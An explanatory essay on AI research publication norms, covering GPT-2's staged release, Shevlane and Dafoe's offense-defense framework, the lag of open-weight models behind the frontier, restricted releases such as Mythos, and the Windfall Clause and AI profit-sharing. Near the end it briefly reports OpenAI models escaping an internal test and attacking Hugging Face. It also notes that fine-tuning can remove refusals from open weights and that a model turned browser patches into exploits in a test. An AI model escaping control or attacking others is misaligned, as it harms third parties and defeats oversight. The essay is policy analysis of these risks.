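A team led from the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes and detects fake news articles. In The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*, Rowan Zellers explained why the team released the code and the smaller versions, and gave the largest version to more than 30 research groups that applied. He thought current models were too clumsy to do much damage, and that a serious adversary could train something bigger than Grover anyway, since Grover had cost only $35,000. He also argued that defenders needed a strong generator to practice against, which he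 compared to "threat modeling" in computer security. Grover could tell its own articles from human-written ones with 92% to 97% accuracy, depending on what the team assumed about the adversary.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, had at first criticized OpenAI, saying that models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. In September, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) presented Salesforce's own model, which was slightly larger than GPT-2, and the company released it in full. Socher now accepted that people might misuse such models. In Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation*, he argued that researchers needed access to them to guard against misuse, as in information security.

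Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, went further and rebuilt the full-size GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They stressed that the two students had never worked on language models before, so many other people could do the same. But the students had adapted Grover's published code and kept most of its settings, so their success shows how much one open release eases the next, as well as how easy GPT-2 was to copy.

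OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. OpenAI reported that by August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model, and that none had yet published a full-size version. The Grover team and the AI company Hugging Face had adopted similar staged releases. Voluntary restraint thus lasted about six months. With the final release, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but admitted that it could not know of every threat. This doesn't settle the dispute, because misuse would have been rare whether the caution had worked or had been unnecessary.

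### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe noticed that both sides had borrowed their terms from software security. Gokaslan had told them, for example, that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI had waited several. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether such comparisons are sound. They applied the idea of an offense-defense balance to scientific knowledge, comparing how much a given piece of it helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. They considered only deliberate misuse, not structural risk, though an appendix suggests that a similar analysis could cover careless users.

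Publication helps attackers less if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call *counterfactual possession*. Attackers might discover it themselves or learn it from each other. Another research group might also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore that possibility.

To benefit from published research, attackers must also be able to *absorb and apply* it. They have to read and understand it, and it has to contain enough of what they need. Defensive research can help them too if it is transferable, as when someone studies a detector to evade it.

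Both factors matter for defenders as well. A warning achieves little if everyone already knew of the danger, and an insight achieves little if the defenders would soon have had it themselves. Whether they can turn the knowledge into protection then depends on:

- *Resources for finding solutions.* How many more people will work on a defense because of the publication?
- *Availability of effective solutions.* A superficial weakness may have a complete fix, while one built into the fundamentals may have none. If defenders can only detect the attack, that may or may not be enough to stop or deter it.
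- *Cost of spreading the solution.* One company can change a website for all its users at once, but a better door lock has to go into each door.

The greater the potential harm, the more it matters whether publication helps attackers or defenders, so a flaw in Facebook matters more than the same flaw in a small website. Researchers can also choose what to disclose, from a general insight to detailed results, code, data, trained weights and easy-to-use tools. They can publish defensive tools and hold back the rest.

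### The Goldilocks zone

The actors who gain most from a publication are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone" and sketch it as a curve. A simple way to express the idea is to let *a* be the chance that an actor can use the knowledge after publication, and *d* the chance that the same actor would have discovered and used it anyway. The gain from publication is

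a − d

In an example with invented numbers, an amateur with *a* = 0.1 and *d* = 0 gains 0.1, as does a state laboratory with *a* = 1 and *d* = 0.9. A competent criminal group with *a* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1 gains 0.7.

Which actors benefit from a publication depends on what researchers disclose. A deep insight helps highly capable actors who could not quite have reached it themselves. If only a handful of scientists could have had the idea, it helps even actors who are nearly as capable as those scientists. Code is most useful to less capable actors, since experts could write it themselves from the paper. Model weights help people who cannot pay for the training.

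In 2019, GPT-2's weights were worth about $50,000 to someone with the Brown students' skills. Weights matter much more for today's models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) lists the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, roughly 1,800 times as many as GPT-2. Hardly any criminal group could train such a model, but many could rent the hardware to run one.

### A software bug and a cloned voice

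Comparing two cases makes the framework easier to follow. In the first, a researcher reports an ordinary bug to the software's maker before publishing it. The second is a fraud from March 2019, described in The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019). The head of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss at the German parent company, down to the slight accent. The caller told him to pay a Hungarian supplier within the hour, and he sent €220,000. The firm's insurer believed the criminals had used commercial voice software.

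Shevlane and Dafoe discuss the availability and cost of solutions in the most detail. The other entries in the table apply their definitions to the two cases.

| Factor | Software bug | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' counterfactual possession | Likely, since finding a bug is usually easier than making a scientific discovery | Unlikely for the original research, likely once companies sell the software |
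| Attackers' capacity to apply it | High with ready-made attack code, lower with only a description | Low with only a research paper, high with a commercial product |
| Defenders' counterfactual possession | Often low, because a program has many hidden bugs and the maker may not know this one | High for the warning, since impersonation is an obvious misuse |
| Defenders' capacity to apply it | High, because the maker knows the code | High for security firms, low for a person answering the phone |
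| Resources for finding a solution | The maker has programmers and a reason to act | Some firms develop detectors, but nobody is responsible for all phone calls |
| Availability of a solution | A patch usually removes the flaw completely | Detectors may miss fakes, flag real voices and require surveillance of calls |
| Cost of spreading it | Low with automatic updates | High, because many people and firms must change their habits |

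Publishing the bug probably helps defenders on balance, at least once the patch is ready. Publishing the voice research looks worse for defenders, because people reasonably rely on voices to recognize each other, and no software update can stop them from doing so.

That argument is somewhat too pessimistic about this fraud, which needed a bank transfer as well as a voice. When the criminals called again for a second payment, the executive was suspicious because the call came from an Austrian number and a promised reimbursement had not arrived. A firm can require its staff to call back on a known number before they send money. This takes little effort and works even if staff still trust voices. Families have no such payment procedures, so the argument holds better for them.

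Shevlane and Dafoe used other fields to show how unusual software is. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Research that helps people make a dangerous virus may offer little protection if nobody can develop a vaccine, as with HIV. Publishing research on uranium enrichment in the 1960s would have been worse, because knowing how to make fuel for a nuclear bomb does not help anyone build a shelter.

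### The limits of detection

Some researchers hoped that detectors could protect against AI text as patches protect software. OpenAI estimated that its November 2019 detector caught about 95% of the full GPT-2's text. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, and one post in a hundred was machine-written, then among 10,000 posts it would flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and 495 human ones. That means 84% of the flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. At 99.9%, about 9% of the flagged posts would be human-written.

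Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team removed every article its detector had caught, the detector did worse on the rest unless the team trained it on many of the new examples. Shevlane and Dafoe were therefore wary of making detectors freely available.

### Does the conclusion hold?

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research has net negative security value "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than publishing computer security research does. They did not count publications, estimate the harm from any of them or say how large a fraction would be significant. The comparison with computer security is better supported, because software flaws are plausibly easier to fix than the weaknesses AI can exploit. The examples from other fields show only that publication can be harmful, because they chose cases that lacked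 a good defense.

They acknowledged that a negative security value would not by itself justify secrecy, because openness also speeds up science and lets outsiders see what laboratories are doing. The training dataset that two Brown students made in defiance of OpenAI's caution benefited both research and security. It helped Facebook researchers train a model called RoBERTa, which OpenAI then used to build its detector for GPT-2's output. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reports that the dataset was downloaded about 1.2 million times in one month of 2023.

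Shevlane and Dafoe were more convincing when they advised researchers to judge a whole line of research rather than a single paper. Some critics had called GPT-2 useless for propaganda because nobody could steer what it wrote, but Grover and CTRL, which users could direct with headlines or keywords, appeared within months.

Their instruction to ignore what others will publish is harder to defend. They asked researchers to consider instead which decision they would want the whole field to make. That is a good question for a field setting its norms. If ten groups each publish because they expect the other nine to, all ten publish, even if all of them would have preferred restraint. But if a group knows that a rival will publish next month regardless, withholding its own work delays publication by only a month, and the group will overestimate the benefit if it ignores the rival. It needs to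 know both which rule would be best for everyone and how many others will follow it. In 2019 several groups followed OpenAI's restraint for a time, but two did not, which was enough to undermine it.

### Structured access and marginal risk

In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane proposed an alternative to both publishing a model and keeping it secret, in which developers keep the model on their own computers and let people use it through a controlled interface. The developer can then limit what users do, watch for misuse and withdraw access, while users still get much of the benefit. OpenAI had taken a step in this direction by sharing the larger GPT-2 models with selected partners. Zellers had rejected a similar compromise in The Gradient because he expected that such an interface would either fail to stop malicious users or hinder research on defenses.

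Defenders of open weights replied with the idea of "marginal risk", the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with tools such as a search engine or a closed model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that critics should count only this added risk. They found that existing research was too thin to establish it for many kinds of misuse.

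This is close to asking about counterfactual possession, except that Shevlane and Dafoe also told researchers to disregard the argument that a paper adds only a little to the existing literature. Small additions can accumulate. If ten successive releases each increase the number of capable attackers by 10%, each one looks minor, but together they multiply the number by about 2.6. Marginal risk is the right measure of a single release's effect, provided that somebody also tracks the total.

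### What a lag of months means

In late 2026, open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026 (*Open-weight models*). China's GLM-5.3 was the leading open model there.

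Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the gap has narrowed. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months behind by mid-2026. These figures vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones, so public benchmarks may make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

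The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* covers a Lyptus Research study of the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a human. That length had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open models were about 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so they could complete tasks about half as long.

For most attackers, counterfactual possession of a frontier model (getting its capabilities even if the developer doesn't release it) now means waiting for somebody to release a comparable one. The lag is the length of that wait, so it is an estimate of counterfactual publication, which Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ignore. A single American company largely has to plan around the next Chinese release, but governments that could agree on common rules might be able to lengthen the lag.

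The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders can use it. Suppose defenders get a model first and need *D* months to protect themselves, and attackers get an equivalent model after *L* months. Defenders are exposed for *D* − *L* months, or not at all if *D* is smaller than *L*. With a lag of six months, a software company that needs two months is protected before attackers get the model. A hospital that needs two years to replace old equipment is exposed for 18 months, compared with 24 if there were no lag.

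### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic tried something like structured access with Mythos, a model with strong hacking skills. It gave access to Glasswing, a coalition of critical infrastructure companies, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had anything equivalent. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted a spike in vulnerability disclosures after Mythos appeared, which suggests that defenders benefited, although disclosed flaws still have to be repaired.

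Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that restrictions no longer matter because open models are so close to closed ones. That goes too far if defenders can use the months that restrictions give them. In AISI's tests, the best open model of June 2026 matched closed models from the previous November and February. AISI cautioned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos made in April.

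Restricted access also proved unreliable. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Mythos and its sister model Fable, and Anthropic had to disable both for all users. The government lifted the controls about two weeks later. Kahn (2026) argued in *Fable and Mythos are back* that customers learned from the episode not to depend on such models, and that open models became more attractive as a result.

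When OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, the company tried to defend itself with leading American models, but their safeguards hindered it. According to Tech Brew's *A tale of two AIs and an unexpected hack*, it turned to the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. This is close to what Zellers feared in 2019. It also weakens Shevlane and Dafoe's suggestion that defenders are often big technology companies that would have made the discovery anyway. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that a defense which stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* called this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

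Even the software bug, the standard case for openness, now looks less favorable to defenders. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Attackers have always been able to use a published patch to find the flaw, but a cheap model that can exploit it before the update arrives removes much of the defenders' head start. This was a test, so it does not show how often criminals do this.

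Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot recall them or monitor their use, and users can often train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. Maier described how Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3.1 Pro, tried to reduce a dangerous ability itself. Before the planned release of the weights, the company measured the model's skill at writing working exploits and deliberately lowered it. If others cannot easily restore the skill through further training, developers could release models that keep most of their abilities but lack the most dangerous ones.

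## The Windfall Clause and the sharing of AI profits

The Windfall Clause is a plan for the case where AI works as intended and makes its owners extremely rich. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom suggested that an AI firm could promise to share with all of humanity its profits above a very high ceiling, perhaps a trillion dollars a year. He thought the promise would cost little, because any one firm was very unlikely to reach the ceiling.

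Cullen O'Keefe and other GovAI researchers developed the suggestion into a contract. O'Keefe presented it at an effective altruism conference in June 2019, and a short paper, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), followed in December. The paper defined a windfall as profits that a firm could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. A firm would sign before it had any serious prospect of such profits, and would have to donate part of them if it earned them. In the full report, published under the same title in January 2020, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) used 1% of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, as a rough threshold for a windfall. They were not very confident that firms should adopt the clause, and mainly wanted to start a discussion.

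### Why society and firms might want it

The 2019 paper gives four public motives for the clause. AI may destroy jobs, and the money could pay for retraining or for community service that the market doesn't pay for. AI may also concentrate wealth among shareholders. If the economy changes rapidly, payments would give people a financial buffer and make political upheaval less likely. Finally, a costly promise would strengthen the norm that AI should benefit everyone, at a time when critics were dismissing companies' ethical principles as "ethics washing".

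O'Keefe and colleagues gave other reasons for firms to sign. They expected the clause to win goodwill and attract researchers, and cited a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages. The clause might also protect a firm from hostile governments. As a precedent, they cited Union Minière, a mining company in the Belgian Congo that made huge profits from uranium for the first atomic bombs. In 1946, worried about criticism and nationalization, it offered the colonial government a large check for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

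### How much a firm would owe

The Windfall Function is the formula that turns a firm's profits into the amount it owes. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted it to meet six requirements:

- *Transparency.* Outsiders can easily check what a firm owes and whether it has paid.
- *Scale-sensitivity.* The amount depends on the size of the world economy, since a profit that looks enormous today may look modest after decades of fast growth.
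- *Adequacy.* The payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems behind the clause.
- *Pre-windfall commitment.* The firm owes small amounts as it approaches a windfall. This tests the arrangements while little is at stake, and makes it harder for the firm to deny later that it meant to be bound.
- *Incentive alignment.* A firm that earns more always keeps more.
- *Competitiveness.* Signatories do not fall far behind rivals that have not signed.

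"The Windfall Clause" proposed illustrative brackets like those of an income tax, applied to profits before tax. Its example is a firm that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on this slice | Slice in the example | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412 trillion | $24.12 billion |
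| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32 trillion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | $0 |

The total is $488.12 billion, or just under 10% of the firm's profit. Whether this is adequate depends on who receives it. Divided among 10 billion people, roughly the number expected in 2060, it comes to $49 each per year, which is no substitute for a wage. If only the poorest billion received it, they would get $488 each per year, which could matter a great deal.

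The brackets apply to each firm separately, so the total owed also depends on how many firms share the profits. One firm earning 10% of GWP would owe 1.809% of GWP. Ten firms earning 1% each would owe only 0.09% in total, about a twentieth as much, though their shareholders might be just as rich. The sample function therefore works well if one company wins the AI market but poorly if several divide it.

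### What the promise would cost

O'Keefe and colleagues supposed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060, and that it would then owe $488.12 billion every year forever. Discounting at 10% a year, they put the expected cost at $649 million in 2019. Their formula, in billions of dollars, is

0.01 × Σ 488.12 × 0.9ᵗ, for t = 41, 42, 43, …

Multiplying each payment by 0.9 for every year of delay is equivalent to a discount rate of 11.1%, not 10%. A 10% rate means dividing by 1.1 each year. The gap grows over four decades, and the 10% rate gives an expected cost of about $1.08 billion.

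They compared their figure with the $414 million that Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave that year, and found that the clause would cost only about 60% more. With the corrected figure of $1.08 billion, it would cost 160% more. But that amount covers all future years, not just one. Spread over time, it is equivalent to about $108 million a year, so the promise would still have been cheap by the standards of corporate giving.

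The result depends much more on how likely and how soon the windfall is. If the chance were 10% and payments began in ten years, the same calculation would give $207 billion. O'Keefe and colleagues called the project time-sensitive because a firm that expects a windfall soon has far more to lose by signing.

### The legal case

Directors of an American company must act in its best interests, so shareholders might challenge a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues relied on the business judgment rule, under which courts largely defer to directors' decisions. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, also requires donations to be reasonable. Courts there take some guidance from the tax code, which lets companies deduct gifts of up to 10% of taxable income. Under the sample brackets, payments would exceed 10% of a firm's profits once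 those profits reached about 1.9% of gross world product.

The report argues that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. It compares the promise to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, when it was valued at $100 million, and he eventually made over $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been far too much pay for running such a small company, but the options were worth far less at the time.

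The comparison with stock options supports judging the clause in advance, but options also give an executive a reason to raise the company's value. Directors who signed the clause would have to cite goodwill, which is harder to measure. O'Keefe and colleagues found few modern challenges to corporate gifts in American courts, and none had succeeded, though those gifts were all far smaller. The issue is less pressing for Anthropic and OpenAI, which are now public benefit corporations. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) explained that companies use this legal form when they pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good.

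### Who would spend the money

Under the clause, a firm would sign a contract with a separate "distributor", which would receive and spend the donations. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted distributors to spend effectively, answer for their decisions, have public legitimacy and keep the firms willing to take part. They suggested options such as popular elections for some of the decision-makers, legal duties to act for the beneficiaries, and a right for individuals to challenge the spending in court.

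The aims of the Windfall Clause can conflict. The report allows firms some influence over the spending to encourage them to sign, but one purpose of the clause is to limit the power that a windfall gives its owners. The report also leaves open whether the money should go to countries or to individuals, and whether poorer countries should get more.

### Taxes, evasion and the courts

One objection is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded in the 2019 paper that taxation might be better overall, but argued that the clause needs only the consent of individual firms, while a major tax reform needs a political majority. Most taxes also benefit the country that collects them, whereas the clause could help people anywhere. A contract could reduce what a firm owes if taxes and donations together became too heavy.

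The point about other countries is persuasive, because a government has little reason to tax its own companies for the benefit of foreigners. But the 2020 report also tells firms that signing may make governments less likely to tax them heavily. If a promise worth 10% of profits prevents a tax that would have raised 30%, the public loses money.

O'Keefe and colleagues also considered three ways a firm might try to avoid paying. It could shift profits to a subsidiary, but the contract can cover the whole corporate group. It could pay the money out as dividends, but companies may pay dividends only from what remains after their liabilities, which include the Windfall Clause obligation if it is legally binding. Or it could sell its AI to a firm that has not signed. The sale price would count as profit, so shareholders would gain only if the buyer paid more than the AI was worth to the seller.

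These replies deal with a firm that tries to move its profits. They are less helpful if the firm never reports profits. An AI company can spend nearly all its revenue on computing power and research, and become more valuable and powerful while declaring little income. The report mentions unnecessary spending as a form of evasion, but spending on computing power and research may be sensible for an AI company.

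Another enforcement problem is the remedy, meaning what a court could make a firm do if it broke its promise. The report recommends unambiguous terms, which courts are more likely to enforce, and small early payments as evidence that the firm intended to be bound. These measures help if a firm disputes the contract, but not if it ignores the court. A company earning 2% of the world's output might have enough money to fight the case for decades, or enough political influence to have the law changed. The 2019 paper says the clause alone probably cannot deal with deliberate defiance.

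### Could the clause make a race safer?

Bova, Müller and Harack gave firms another reason to sign in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). They extended a model of an AI race in which firms can move faster by neglecting safety. If the winner has promised to share its profits, losing is less bad, so each firm has less reason to neglect safety.

A simplified version shows how every firm can come out ahead. Suppose that equally matched firms race for a prize and a disaster would leave them all with nothing. The clause takes a share *g* of the winner's prize and lowers the risk of disaster from *d₀* to *d₁*. Even if the firms get no benefit from the donations, each gains on average when

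(1 − g)(1 − d₁) > 1 − d₀

If the clause takes 10% and reduces the risk from 30% to 20%, each firm can expect 72% of its original share of the prize instead of 70%. If the risk falls only to 25%, each firm can expect 67.5% and is better off without the clause.

Bova and colleagues found that firms benefit from joining in many scenarios, and join more often when the race is more dangerous. Firms rarely wanted to withdraw, even after learning how capable their rivals were. The model assumes that the race has a winner, that moving faster makes development less safe, and that firms believe each other's promises. The last assumption is the most doubtful, given the problem of remedies. If a firm expects its rival to break the contract after winning, the contract gives it no reason to slow down.

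### OpenAI's profit cap

No leading AI firm is known to have signed a Windfall Clause, but OpenAI adopted something similar in 2019. It changed from a nonprofit into a "capped-profit" company, in which the first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap was binding because it was part of the investors' terms, and it depended on the return on each investment rather than the company's share of the world economy.

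In October 2025 OpenAI removed the cap on returns by switching to ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. It also received the right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation decides how to spend its money, and announced an initial $25 billion for health and for protection against AI's risks.

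The foundation thus exchanged a claim on nearly all of an extreme windfall for a large stake that has value even without one. This may have been a good trade if a windfall was unlikely, but it was a bad one in the case of an extreme windfall, which the cap was meant for. The episode also shows that the parties to a binding promise can cancel it by agreeing to new terms, which is a reason to give outsiders the right to object.

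OpenAI has continued to promise that the public will share in AI's profits. But in October 2026, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had settled how its proposals would work or who would choose the beneficiaries.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, a month before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic announced a Public Benefit Fund. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholder approval. The board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might donate large sums to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. It cannot use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

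At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, 5% of its shares would be worth about $48 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic said the fund and earlier pledges would together commit roughly 20% of its shares to public benefit. The founders have separately promised to donate 80% of their wealth.

The 2% additions resemble a variant in the 2020 report, in which a firm gives new shares to a nonprofit when its profits or market value pass a certain level. The total added depends on how Anthropic counts each 50% rise in its value. If the company became ten times as valuable and each step were half of the baseline, there would be 18 steps and the fund could reach 41%. If each step were instead 50% above the previous one, there would be five steps and the fund could reach 15%. The board may also decide to add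 nothing.

It is unclear whether stockholders have approved the initial 5%, which Ortutay still described as a pledge on 16 November. Approval should not be difficult to get, at least in an ordinary vote after the share sale. Anthropic gave its founders' company a special share with 50.1% of the general vote, so the founders could pass the measure alone.

Control over the spending is a bigger weakness. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of the company that promises to pay it, whereas under the Windfall Clause a separate distributor could sue a firm that failed to pay. Anthropic does have an outside check in its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Zinner (2026) explained in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors. But Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together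 can overrule the trust.

Other promises are even looser. The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reported that Elon Musk had promised to give every child in America one SpaceX share the following year. Google set a more encouraging precedent before its share sale in 2004, when it pledged about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation. According to the 2020 report, it followed through the next year.

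### The sample brackets today

When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, no technology firm would have owed anything under their brackets. Apple's profit in 2018 was about 0.06% of GWP, and only the oil company Saudi Aramco was above 0.1%, the level at which payments would begin. In 2025, GWP was roughly $117 trillion, which put that threshold at $117 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, exceeded it with a profit of about $159 billion before tax, or 0.14% of GWP. It would have owed 1% of the $42 billion above the threshold, about $420 million. The chipmaker Nvidia earned about $120 billion even after tax in the year to January 2026, so it would have owed a smaller sum.

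These are the small early payments the report proposed as a test. Alphabet's profit would have to grow more than sevenfold, to about $1.17 trillion, before the 20% rate applied.

Anthropic would owe nothing under the sample brackets, which depend on profit. It had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 but reported a loss of about $80 billion. Mowshowitz explained that Anthropic's shares had become more valuable, which forced it to revalue notes that convert into shares and so reduced its reported profit.

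A fund that holds shares avoids this problem, because it gains as soon as investors expect large profits. O'Keefe and colleagues had noticed this advantage and called a function based on market value especially promising, but they also saw that a firm might have to pay in a year without profits. Giving shares instead of cash largely solves this, but the fund must then sell them or wait for dividends before it can help anyone, and their value may fall in the meantime.
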